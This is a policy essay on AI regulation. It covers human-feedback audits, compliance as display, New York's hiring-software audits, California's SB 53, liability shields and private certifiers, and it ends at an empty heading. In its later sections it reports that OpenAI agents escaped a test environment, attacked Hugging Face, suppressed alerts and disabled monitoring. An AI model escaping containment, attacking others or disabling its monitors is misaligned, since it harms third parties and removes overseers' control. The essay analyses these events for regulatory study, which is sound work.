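Requiring human labels ensures that developers collect people's reactions to actual answers, including answers nobody foresaw when writing the rules. The labels also show where people disagree. But developers can meet the requirement without using much human judgment if raters rely on chatbots or the labels barely affect training. Larkfield could collect 100,000 genuine comparisons and then give the resulting reward model 1% of the weight in training, with an AI judge supplying the other 99%. An inspector who only counted labels would not detect this. The law would have to require Larkfield to show that removing the human data changes how the model behaves.

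Audits need far less labor, and they can estimate how often the AI judge is wrong. If Larkfield draws 1,000 of its 100,000 AI labels at random and has people redo them, it will get a good estimate of common errors but may miss rare ones. If one label in 1,000 contains a certain serious mistake, the sample has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is about 90%. Larkfield would do better to add to the audit pairs on the most dangerous subjects and pairs where two AI judges disagree.

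A pass mark for audits is also hard to set. People disagree so often that an AI that judges as well as any person would fail an audit requiring it to match the auditor in 95% of cases. Auditors could instead look for serious errors and ignore differences of taste.

The easiest way to turn an audit into checkbox compliance is to show auditors the AI's answer and ask whether they agree. The radiologists' results suggest that auditors would tend to go along with it, so they should label the pair before they see what the AI chose. The company or regulator could also plant some labels known to be wrong and count how many the auditors catch, which would distinguish an inattentive auditor from an excellent judge.

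Written principles let people influence every judgment the AI makes, and they are much easier for outsiders to examine than human labels. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels, even if the developer publishes them, whereas anyone can read a short list of rules. A named official or a public panel can approve the list and later amend it.

But a principle matters only if the judge follows it. A board can quickly approve "Choose the less harmful answer," which leaves almost everything to how the judge already interprets harm. In the Constitutional AI experiments, using more principles didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores of the rewritten answers, which suggests that the model may have relied largely on what it had already learned about harm. Inspectors could test whether a principle affects the judge's choices by reversing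 it and checking whether the judge chooses differently between the same pairs of answers.

Combining approved principles with blind audits would preserve most of what people can usefully contribute to ordinary training, at a small fraction of the cost of labeling everything. The case for human labels is stronger in fields where experts still notice problems that an AI judge does not detect. Despite their results, Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in areas such as medicine, law and employment. They were writing about 2023 models, and the list of such fields has probably shrunk since. Instead of naming fields, a statute could require expert labels only where blind audits show that experts catch serious errors the AI judge misses.

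## When does compliance become a display?

Compliance becomes a display when courts or regulators accept a company's policies, audits and reports as proof that it obeyed the law, without checking whether they changed anything. This can happen without anyone lying. Scholars described the process in employment and privacy law years before anyone regulated frontier developers, and some of the few measurements of it for AI come from a New York City law on hiring software.

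### How paperwork comes to define the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman based a well-known account of the process on American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* notes in a summary of Edelman's 1992 article that the act doesn't clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out for themselves what obeying it meant. Edelman's book *Working Law* (2016) describes their response in roughly five steps.

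1. Personnel officers, lawyers and consultants tell employers what the vague law probably demands and what might happen if they ignore it.
2. Employers respond with visible structures, such as antidiscrimination policies, complaints procedures and training courses. Others copy them, until a company without them looks suspect.
3. Managers run these structures with the company's usual aims in mind. They may treat a complaint of discrimination as a personality clash to smooth over.
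4. When an employee threatens to sue, the employer cites the structures as evidence of fair treatment.
5. Courts start to accept the structures as compliance without looking closely at whether they work, which gives other employers even more reason to copy them.

Edelman calls this the endogeneity of law, because the law's meaning comes partly from the companies it is supposed to regulate. A personnel manager may set up a complaints procedure in good faith. The problem arises at the last step, when a judge takes the procedure's existence to show that the company doesn't discriminate.

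Virtually all American companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. A Stanford summary of Edelman's *Working law* describes the book as an explanation of why these inequalities persist despite the policies. Their persistence alone is weak evidence that the policies are symbolic, since many other things affect pay and promotion, and the inequalities might have been larger without the policies.

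Companies also have a financial reason to prefer symbols. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) points out that US law in fields from environmental protection to securities reduces or removes the liability of companies that can show "effective" internal compliance structures. But courts and agencies know too little to tell which structures are effective. Suppose an effective monitoring program would cost Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, $10 million a year, while a convincing set of policies and training slides would cost $500,000. If a court can't tell the difference, the other $9.5 million buys safety but no legal benefit. Krawiec's review of the empirical research found little evidence that internal compliance structures deter misconduct, and growing evidence that they don't.

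*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applies Edelman's account to privacy law. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's literature. He concluded that people were mistaking ineffective trainings, audits and paper trails for compliance with the law. His evidence is more direct than national pay figures, but it doesn't measure how much privacy anyone lost.

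Some privacy experts think he goes too far. One critic quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) said it was wrong to conclude that privacy assessments aren't working. The host of TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* thinks many privacy programs are generally good but accepts that they have significant shortcomings.

A law requiring "adequate human feedback" would likely lead to the same sequence. Law firms would tell developers what "adequate" probably means, and rating companies would sell a package to match. After a few years, a court might treat that package as the definition of "adequate".

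### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to screen job candidates to commission an independent audit every year, post the results, and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 30% of the group it selects most often and 21% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.7. In federal discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

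A few months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell students look for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The study can't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the rules cover a software score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law would apply to an employer that gives the score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and references 25%. If the employer changed the score's weight to 37% and the interview's to 38%, the law would no longer apply, although the software would be the same and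 few hiring decisions would change.

The employer makes this judgment itself, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They list seven possible reasons for not finding an audit, and the legal implications of these reasons differ a good deal.

| Why the students might find nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
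|---|---|
| It doesn't use such software | No |
| It decided that the law doesn't cover its software | Not if it applied the definition correctly |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but it must still post any required audit |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly not |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its software |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses software that the law covers |
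| It commissioned an audit and kept the result private | Yes, if the law covers its software |

Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and many may have been right. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid to have software covered by the law audited and then declined to post the audits.

The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but the auditors thought that many, if not most, tools on the market fell below that level. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Wright and colleagues couldn't find out why, and they say they can't prove from their data that employers were hiding bad results.

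Employers had a motive to withhold their audits. A low ratio could help someone suing them under federal discrimination law, while the city's fine for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer to pay for the audit and read it, but not publish it.

The study has limits. It mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The law and the auditing industry were also new.

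A posted audit may not be very informative either. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can leave some historical data out of the audit if they disclose this. They can also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups.

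### The city's enforcement

Employers' discretion is one reason the law is weak, and poor enforcement is another. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits.

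*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one. Several of the 17 might belong to the same company, and some might be lawful. Even so, the difference suggests the city was missing problems a more careful reviewer could see.

Relying on complaints was a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who never learn that software scored their applications don't know to complain. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

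The law may still have done some good. One employer in the survey said it had complied by no longer using such software for New York City jobs, though it still used it elsewhere. A student searching that employer's website would have found no audit, so one of the law's more substantial effects would have looked like a violation. Wright and colleagues think the law's best chance of changing the industry is to make employers measure what their tools do and decide whether they need them.

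### When a safety score mostly measures ability

A company can also make a display out of an accurate number. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning. Across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with these capabilities and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model, get a higher score on these benchmarks and announce progress on safety.

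For example, if a benchmark's correlation with general capability were 0.9, capability would statistically account for 81% of the variation in scores (0.9 squared), leaving 19% for everything else, including safety work.

Suppose a statute requires frontier models to score at least 80% on such a benchmark. Larkfield's old model scored 74%. Its new one, which used ten times the computing power and no new safety work, scores 83% and passes. If other models of similar ability average 87%, Larkfield's model is worse than its peers, but nobody would learn this from the pass. The requirement would also get easier to meet every year as models improved. It would be hardest to meet for small developers, whose weaker models are usually less able to cause a catastrophe.

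A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models give fewer false medical answers, patients benefit whatever the cause, and a law aimed only at false answers could reasonably use the score. But the score isn't evidence that the developer worked on safety, or that the model is safe in other ways, since the same increase in ability might make it better at hacking.

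Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety research by goals that researchers can separate empirically from general capability. A regulator could apply this by comparing each model with others of similar ability. The comparison would expose Larkfield, but it wouldn't help if every developer neglected the same problem, because they would all look average. The regulator would also need to recalculate the correlations regularly, because the study covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

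### Published promises under SB 53

California's SB 53 relies heavily on documents that companies write themselves. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, but they don't have to prove that their safeguards work. Larkfield could keep a promise to monitor its AI agents and report this accurately, even if the monitor missed most of what mattered. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, describing the law's minimum as "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

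*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The narrower protections matter for checkbox compliance because employees are often the only people who can see whether a company uses its framework or merely files it.

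Supporters reply that publication is a way to get evidence. In the July 2025 press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the law's author, Scott Wiener, adopted the phrase "trust, but verify" from a working group that the governor had convened. Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, defend relying on companies, which have much of the relevant expertise, as long as government bodies can check their claims. They also say California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

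Publication also makes a once-voluntary promise enforceable, and SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance. Outsiders can compare companies' published promises as well. If three developers commit to outside testing before every release and Larkfield doesn't, journalists, customers and legislators can ask why.

But penalties for broken promises give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose Larkfield is deciding whether its framework should promise "at least 200 hours of testing by two outside teams before each release" or "testing proportionate to the risk". If it tests for 150 hours, it has broken the first promise and could face a penalty, but it could defend almost any amount of testing under the second. Comparison with other companies pushes Larkfield toward the more specific promise, but only if somebody with influence over it cares about the difference. Singer and colleagues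 list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, and it may be one of the most important.

In a letter to California about its AI rules, OpenAI (2025) encouraged the state to consider a developer compliant once it signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would take the state directly to Edelman's last step, since a signature would count as compliance before anyone had looked at what the company did.

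### The first disputes in 2026

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. As Nolan reported, the framework required special safeguards against models in that category acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

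OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over extended periods, which it called long-range autonomy, and that this model couldn't. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous.

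The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December. The accusation remains unproven, but the dispute supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. Because OpenAI had to publish its framework, a small watchdog could compare it with the company's conduct within days of the release. But OpenAI also wrote the rule, interpreted its unclear wording and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. A New York employer has much the same freedom when deciding whether its software falls under Local Law 144. A framework will do little to restrain a release if the company can settle the framework's ambiguities in the report that accompanies that release.

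The next case was far more serious, but it mostly fell outside SB 53. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. Wiener told Pho it was a mistake to replace his broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, with a narrower law.

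California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public that it tested its models under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a court agrees, this will be a well-documented case of a company having safety policies that it mostly did not follow.

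OpenAI disputes this picture. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said that the suit singles OpenAI out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that since the attack OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but publicly disclosed only 27. If so, anyone comparing developers by their public reports would have seen at most a third of OpenAI's incidents. The omissions may not have violated SB 53, because the law requires companies to report so few incidents.

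Bonta's complaint also cites problems that OpenAI had made public, including an October report that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, so disclosure can help with enforcement even when the disclosure law doesn't apply. But the complaint also gives other developers the same reason as New York's employers to publish less, because candid reports can become evidence against them.

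California is now considering requirements beyond disclosure. Two days after Bonta sued, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Bonta and a state senator have since proposed a bill with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls "speed limits", meant to slow AI development and better manage its risks. Mandatory standards would give inspectors something firmer to check than a company's own promises, but the state would have to decide which safeguards work well enough to require.

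## Can following the required method protect a developer from liability?

If California requires particular safeguards, the first developer sued after using them will argue that it complied with the law. In most American cases, this argument would help its defense but not decide the case. Legislatures can strengthen the defense, and several have tried. But stronger protection gives developers less reason to do more than the law requires.

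### Compliance as evidence of care

Most American lawsuits over accidental harm fall under tort law, which comes mainly from state courts. The American Law Institute, a private body, summarizes that law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under Section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a product that violates a safety statute is automatically defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. Courts take compliance into account, but they can still find a compliant product defective.

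Negligence law works much the same way, which matters because courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product. Courts usually treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, but they treat compliance only as evidence of reasonable care.

If victims sue Larkfield, the report it filed under the imaginary statute will count in its favor. But the victims' lawyers can reply that Larkfield's own researchers had found a better method that the company didn't use. The jury could well decide that a careful developer would have used both methods.

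Compliance also helps a developer's defense only if the rule addresses the risk that caused the harm. A rule about human feedback is relevant if the model gave someone dangerous advice, but hardly relevant if thieves copied the model from a badly protected server.

Sometimes a judge can go further and hold that a compliant product isn't defective, so the jury never considers the question. A comment on section 4 suggests this may be appropriate if the rule is recent, covers the exact feature in dispute, and came from a thorough, expert process. If the company misled the agency that wrote the rule, compliance deserves little or no weight.

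A 2023 statute requiring RLHF might have seemed recent enough to support a developer's defense in a lawsuit that year. By 2026 the statute would have been out of date, and it would never have covered agents. The default rule therefore limits the damage from premature standardization, because following an old method becomes a weaker defense as better methods appear.

### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

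Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. If Congress preempts a tort claim, the victim loses that claim however careless the company was. Two Supreme Court cases about medical products show how much preemption depends on the statute and on what the regulator did.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a patient's tort claims over a balloon catheter that burst in his artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale, a process that takes the agency an average of 1,200 hours per application. A 1976 statute bars states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones for such devices, and the justices counted tort-law duties as "requirements". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the vote was 8 to 1.

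Makers of most new devices took an easier route, showing that their device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and fully approved only 32. The Court had ruled earlier that clearance by the easier route didn't block lawsuits, because the FDA reviewed those devices for equivalence, not safety.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of a drug's warnings did not protect the manufacturer from liability. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after a clinician injected Wyeth's antinausea drug into her vein and it entered an artery. The trial judge told jurors that they could consider the FDA's approval but that it didn't prove the warnings were adequate, and they awarded her $7.4 million. The justices upheld the verdict because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning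 without waiting for the FDA's permission, and federal law made the company responsible for its label at all times. The trial court had also found that the FDA paid no more than passing attention to the risk in question.

A general requirement to train on human feedback looks much more like the easier route for devices than like full approval, since no regulator would have examined the particular model. But the wording of a federal AI law could matter more than this comparison. If Congress barred states from adding "requirements" for developers, courts might read the ban as covering negligence suits too, even if most legislators had only state AI statutes in mind. A sentence preserving tort claims would reduce this risk.

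Full approval also limits what the manufacturer can change. Medtronic needed the FDA's permission for any change that affected the catheter's safety. A developer that wanted the same protection for a model might have to accept the same restriction, which would slow down repairs as well as reckless changes.

### Four strengths of protection

A legislature can choose among four forms of protection. The weakest treats compliance as evidence for the jury to weigh. A rebuttable presumption is stronger, because the court assumes that a compliant developer took reasonable care unless the other side proves otherwise. Since a victim who alleges negligence already has to prove carelessness, the presumption matters mainly if the court requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if jurors are reluctant to contradict an official finding.

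A developer that uses an affirmative defense has to prove that it met certain conditions. If it does, it wins even if it was careless in some other respect. Immunity rules out a whole class of claims, often early enough to avoid a trial. The two overlap in practice because AI bills usually attach conditions to immunity.

The laws and bills in the table differ as much in which claims they limit as in how strongly they limit them.

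| Law or bill | Form of protection | Claims it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of conformity | Rebuttable presumption | Regulators' claims that a company broke the Act | Depends on the EU publishing references to harmonised standards |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Rebuttable presumption, plus an affirmative defense | The attorney general's suits over discrimination by AI | Passed in 2024; legislators postponed it in 2025 |
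| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Affirmative defense | The attorney general's suits under the act | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | A defense for certified developers | Suits over injury and property damage | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Act | Conditional immunity | Suits over critical harms | Introduced in February 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Conditional immunity | Suits over AI errors in professional services, such as medicine or law | Introduced in June 2025 |

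Under the Texas act, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially follows a recognized risk framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI. But only the attorney general can sue under the act, so the defense doesn't help a company when an injured person sues it for negligence. The Colorado act, as passed in 2024, had the same limit.

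The bills that would affect victims' own suits require less. Like the Illinois bill, Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act relies mainly on publication. A developer would have to release and update documents describing its model and the instructions that shape its behavior. Neither bill makes the protection depend on whether the safeguards work.

Europe treats regulatory duties and compensation separately. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, is due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective. Compliance does not create a presumption that the product was safe. However, a company can avoid liability if the defect resulted from obeying the law. If a European law required RLHF, a developer might argue that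 the required training caused the flattery that harmed a user.

### What a shield does to incentives

Suppose an accident with Larkfield's model would cause $100 million of harm. After Larkfield takes the step the law requires, the probability of the accident is 3%. A further precaution would cost $1 million and cut the probability to 1%.

If Larkfield must pay for any harm, its expected liability is $3 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. The precaution costs $1 million and reduces expected liability by $2 million, so Larkfield has a financial reason to take it. With full immunity, Larkfield's expected liability is zero either way, though it might still take the precaution to protect its reputation. If it doesn't, Larkfield saves $1 million and the public bears an extra $2 million of expected harm.

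Weaker protection can produce the same result. The next table assumes that victims have the same chance of winning whether or not Larkfield takes the precaution.

| Chance that victims win if the accident happens | Liability saved by the precaution | Gain or loss after its $1 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 million | $1 million gain |
| 70% | $1.4 million | $400,000 gain |
| 40% | $800,000 | $200,000 loss |
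| 0% (full immunity) | $0 | $1 million loss |

A presumption that lowered victims' chances of winning from 70% to 40% would make the precaution unprofitable. Negligence law gives Larkfield a somewhat stronger incentive than the table shows, because a company that takes the precaution also looks more careful in court. If taking the precaution guaranteed that Larkfield would win, it would be worthwhile whenever victims otherwise had more than a one-in-three chance of winning.

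Liability can be a weak incentive even without a shield. If Larkfield had only $20 million, it could pay for at most a fifth of the harm, so the precaution would save it just $400,000 in expected liability, less than half of what the precaution costs. Much richer companies have the same problem if the possible harm is catastrophic.

Victims may also struggle to prove that the model caused their loss. A fraud victim may never learn which model the fraudster used, and the developer can argue that another model would have worked just as well. The case for a shield is strongest when causation is this hard to prove. Suppose that the basic safety step is voluntary, costs $800,000 and cuts the probability of the accident from 10% to 3%, and that victims win only one case in ten. Without a shield, the step lowers Larkfield's expected liability from $1 million to $300,000. The $700,000 saving is less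 than the step costs, so Larkfield skips it. If the step brings immunity, it saves Larkfield the full $1 million, so the company takes the step. Expected harm to the public then falls from $10 million to $3 million.

The shield still removes any liability reason to take the second precaution, which costs $1 million. But when victims win so rarely, that precaution would save Larkfield only $200,000, so the company wouldn't have taken it even without the shield.

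This argument applies to voluntary schemes. If the law already requires and enforces the basic step, protecting Larkfield from liability rewards it for something it had to do anyway.

### Ball's private certifiers

The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would write its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one body, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort for harm from other people's misuse of its models.

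Ball compares AI to the phone network and the electricity grid. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be just as unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for everything people do with its models. Liability in tort often depends on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Ball argues that because people use intelligence in everything they do, it is hard to name a misuse of machine intelligence that its developer could not have foreseen.

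Ball also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Because tort law develops through individual cases, the first substantive safety standards might come from judges and juries with no special expertise, in whatever disputes happened to reach them. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set back the American industry by months while it competes with China.

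With fixed rules, a developer knows which precautions will satisfy a court and can plan for them, and an insurer can price the remaining risk. But such rules are less attractive when nobody yet knows the best precautions. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) defends two state bills that would have required developers to act reasonably to prevent disasters. Ball had criticized one of them, California's SB 1047, partly for being unclear. Salib replies that all laws contain some vague terms, and that broad ones have advantages while the best precautions remain unknown. Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer has to keep up as methods improve, even before a legislature or certifier acts.

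Under Ball's scheme, developers might choose the most lenient certifier. His main safeguard is that the commission can revoke the license of a certifier that ignores violations, which immediately ends liability protection for every developer it certified. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a careless certifier, even one that would give it an easy audit. A certifier can also withdraw protection from an individual developer, and the protection never covers reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff come from the industry.

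Ball himself calls the collective penalty a blunt instrument. It may also be too severe to use. If four of the five largest developers had chosen the same certifier, revoking its license would expose all four to lawsuits because of one company's failure. The commission would face enormous pressure to issue only a warning, and the developers would know this when choosing a certifier. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, since banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities.

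The comparison with phone companies is also weaker than it first appears, because a phone company can't easily recognize a fraudulent call, while a developer can train its model to refuse some requests and watch for suspicious use. Ball himself lists making models harder to jailbreak and monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only frontier developers can take primary responsibility. If a developer can prevent some misuse more cheaply than anyone else, removing its liability also removes a reason to do so. Ball would answer that the certifier can require those measures, but then the public depends on the certifier knowing which ones are worthwhile. In the Larkfield example, the certifier would have to notice the $1 million precaution before Larkfield had any reason to mention it.

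Victims would also lose out. They could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person may be abroad, unidentified or penniless. Ball points out that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for a compensation fund, but his plan doesn't include one.

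Ball also offers weaker versions. The shield could apply only to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, a certified developer would have either a rebuttable presumption of care or no protection. Alternatively, certification could bring only the rebuttable presumption, but for every kind of tort claim. Ball expects some companies would then not take part. The threshold seems the better compromise, because it leaves some liability for the worst disasters and still protects developers from many smaller suits. It would do less about smaller harms, such as the accident in the Larkfield example.

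California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembled Ball's plan. The attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in a lawsuit over injury or property damage.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In his 2025 paper, Ball wrote that few people would dispute a developer's liability if one of its models escaped from a secure test environment and began defrauding strangers. His liability shield therefore excludes harm from a company's own use of its models. The Hugging Face attack came fifteen months later. California's suit over it would probably fall outside the shield for a second reason, because it relies partly on a consumer-protection statute, the Unfair Competition Law.

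The state's other claim is public nuisance, which, as Xinhua explains, concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state isn't suing for negligence, but many of the disputed facts would also be relevant in a negligence case. The California Attorney General argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

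The complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some safeguards while training and testing its models, but includes them in the versions it releases. If so, a law requiring human-feedback training before release would have done little to prevent the attack, and proving compliance would not help OpenAI much against the complaint. The court will need to know how secure the test environment was, who was monitoring the agents and how quickly anyone could have stopped them.

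If the state wins, the judge may also have to decide what OpenAI must change. California wants orders that end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. The parties would argue over what an order for "adequate" monitoring means, but one that names a particular monitoring system could go out of date. Still, a judge can revise an order for one company more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

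The orders may matter more than the fines. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total only about $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted a separate violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

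OpenAI has replied publicly that every major lab has identified the same problem. That argument resembles the old defense of industry custom. American courts consider custom but don't have to accept it as an excuse. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. California's claims are different, but a judge could reason similarly about safeguards that no lab had yet adopted.

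Other plaintiffs are asking courts to judge developers' safeguards. Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits asked the same court for an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

A private injury suit would test the compliance defense more directly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, and a jury deciding such claims could hear evidence that a developer had followed a safety rule. The complaint also includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which generally means taking on a task that protects others and then doing it carelessly. A developer that adopts a safety procedure to strengthen its defense could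 face such a claim if it carries out the procedure badly and someone gets hurt.

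## Do frontier developers write the standards they are judged by?

Frontier developers largely do write the standards they are judged by. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice are both built around the published safety framework, which companies had been writing for about two years when the two texts became final. Lawmakers have mostly started from company practice, and most of the duties that went furthest beyond it were dropped before the bills passed. Developers don't control every law, though, and a few recent rules go beyond what they were already doing.

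This could be harmless, because developers hold most of the expertise and good rules would probably resemble what the better companies do anyway. Or it could mean that a rule survives only if it places no burden on the leading companies.

### From company policy to statute

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test their models before release. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised an executive order and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation.

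The safety framework, the most widely copied idea in frontier AI law, came from a nonprofit, although each company chose its own thresholds. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and stop if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own in December. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI still credits METR with the idea.

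At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks and hold back any model whose risks they couldn't make acceptable. Twenty eventually signed. The EU's Code made the framework a commitment that makes it easier to comply with the AI Act. SB 53 made it a legal duty with penalties, two years after the idea appeared on a company's website.

The Code and SB 53 both weaken the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Under the Code, signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. SB 53 has no such rule. It enforces the promise only if a company includes it in its own framework, as OpenAI does, and the company can later remove it.

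### Which bills passed

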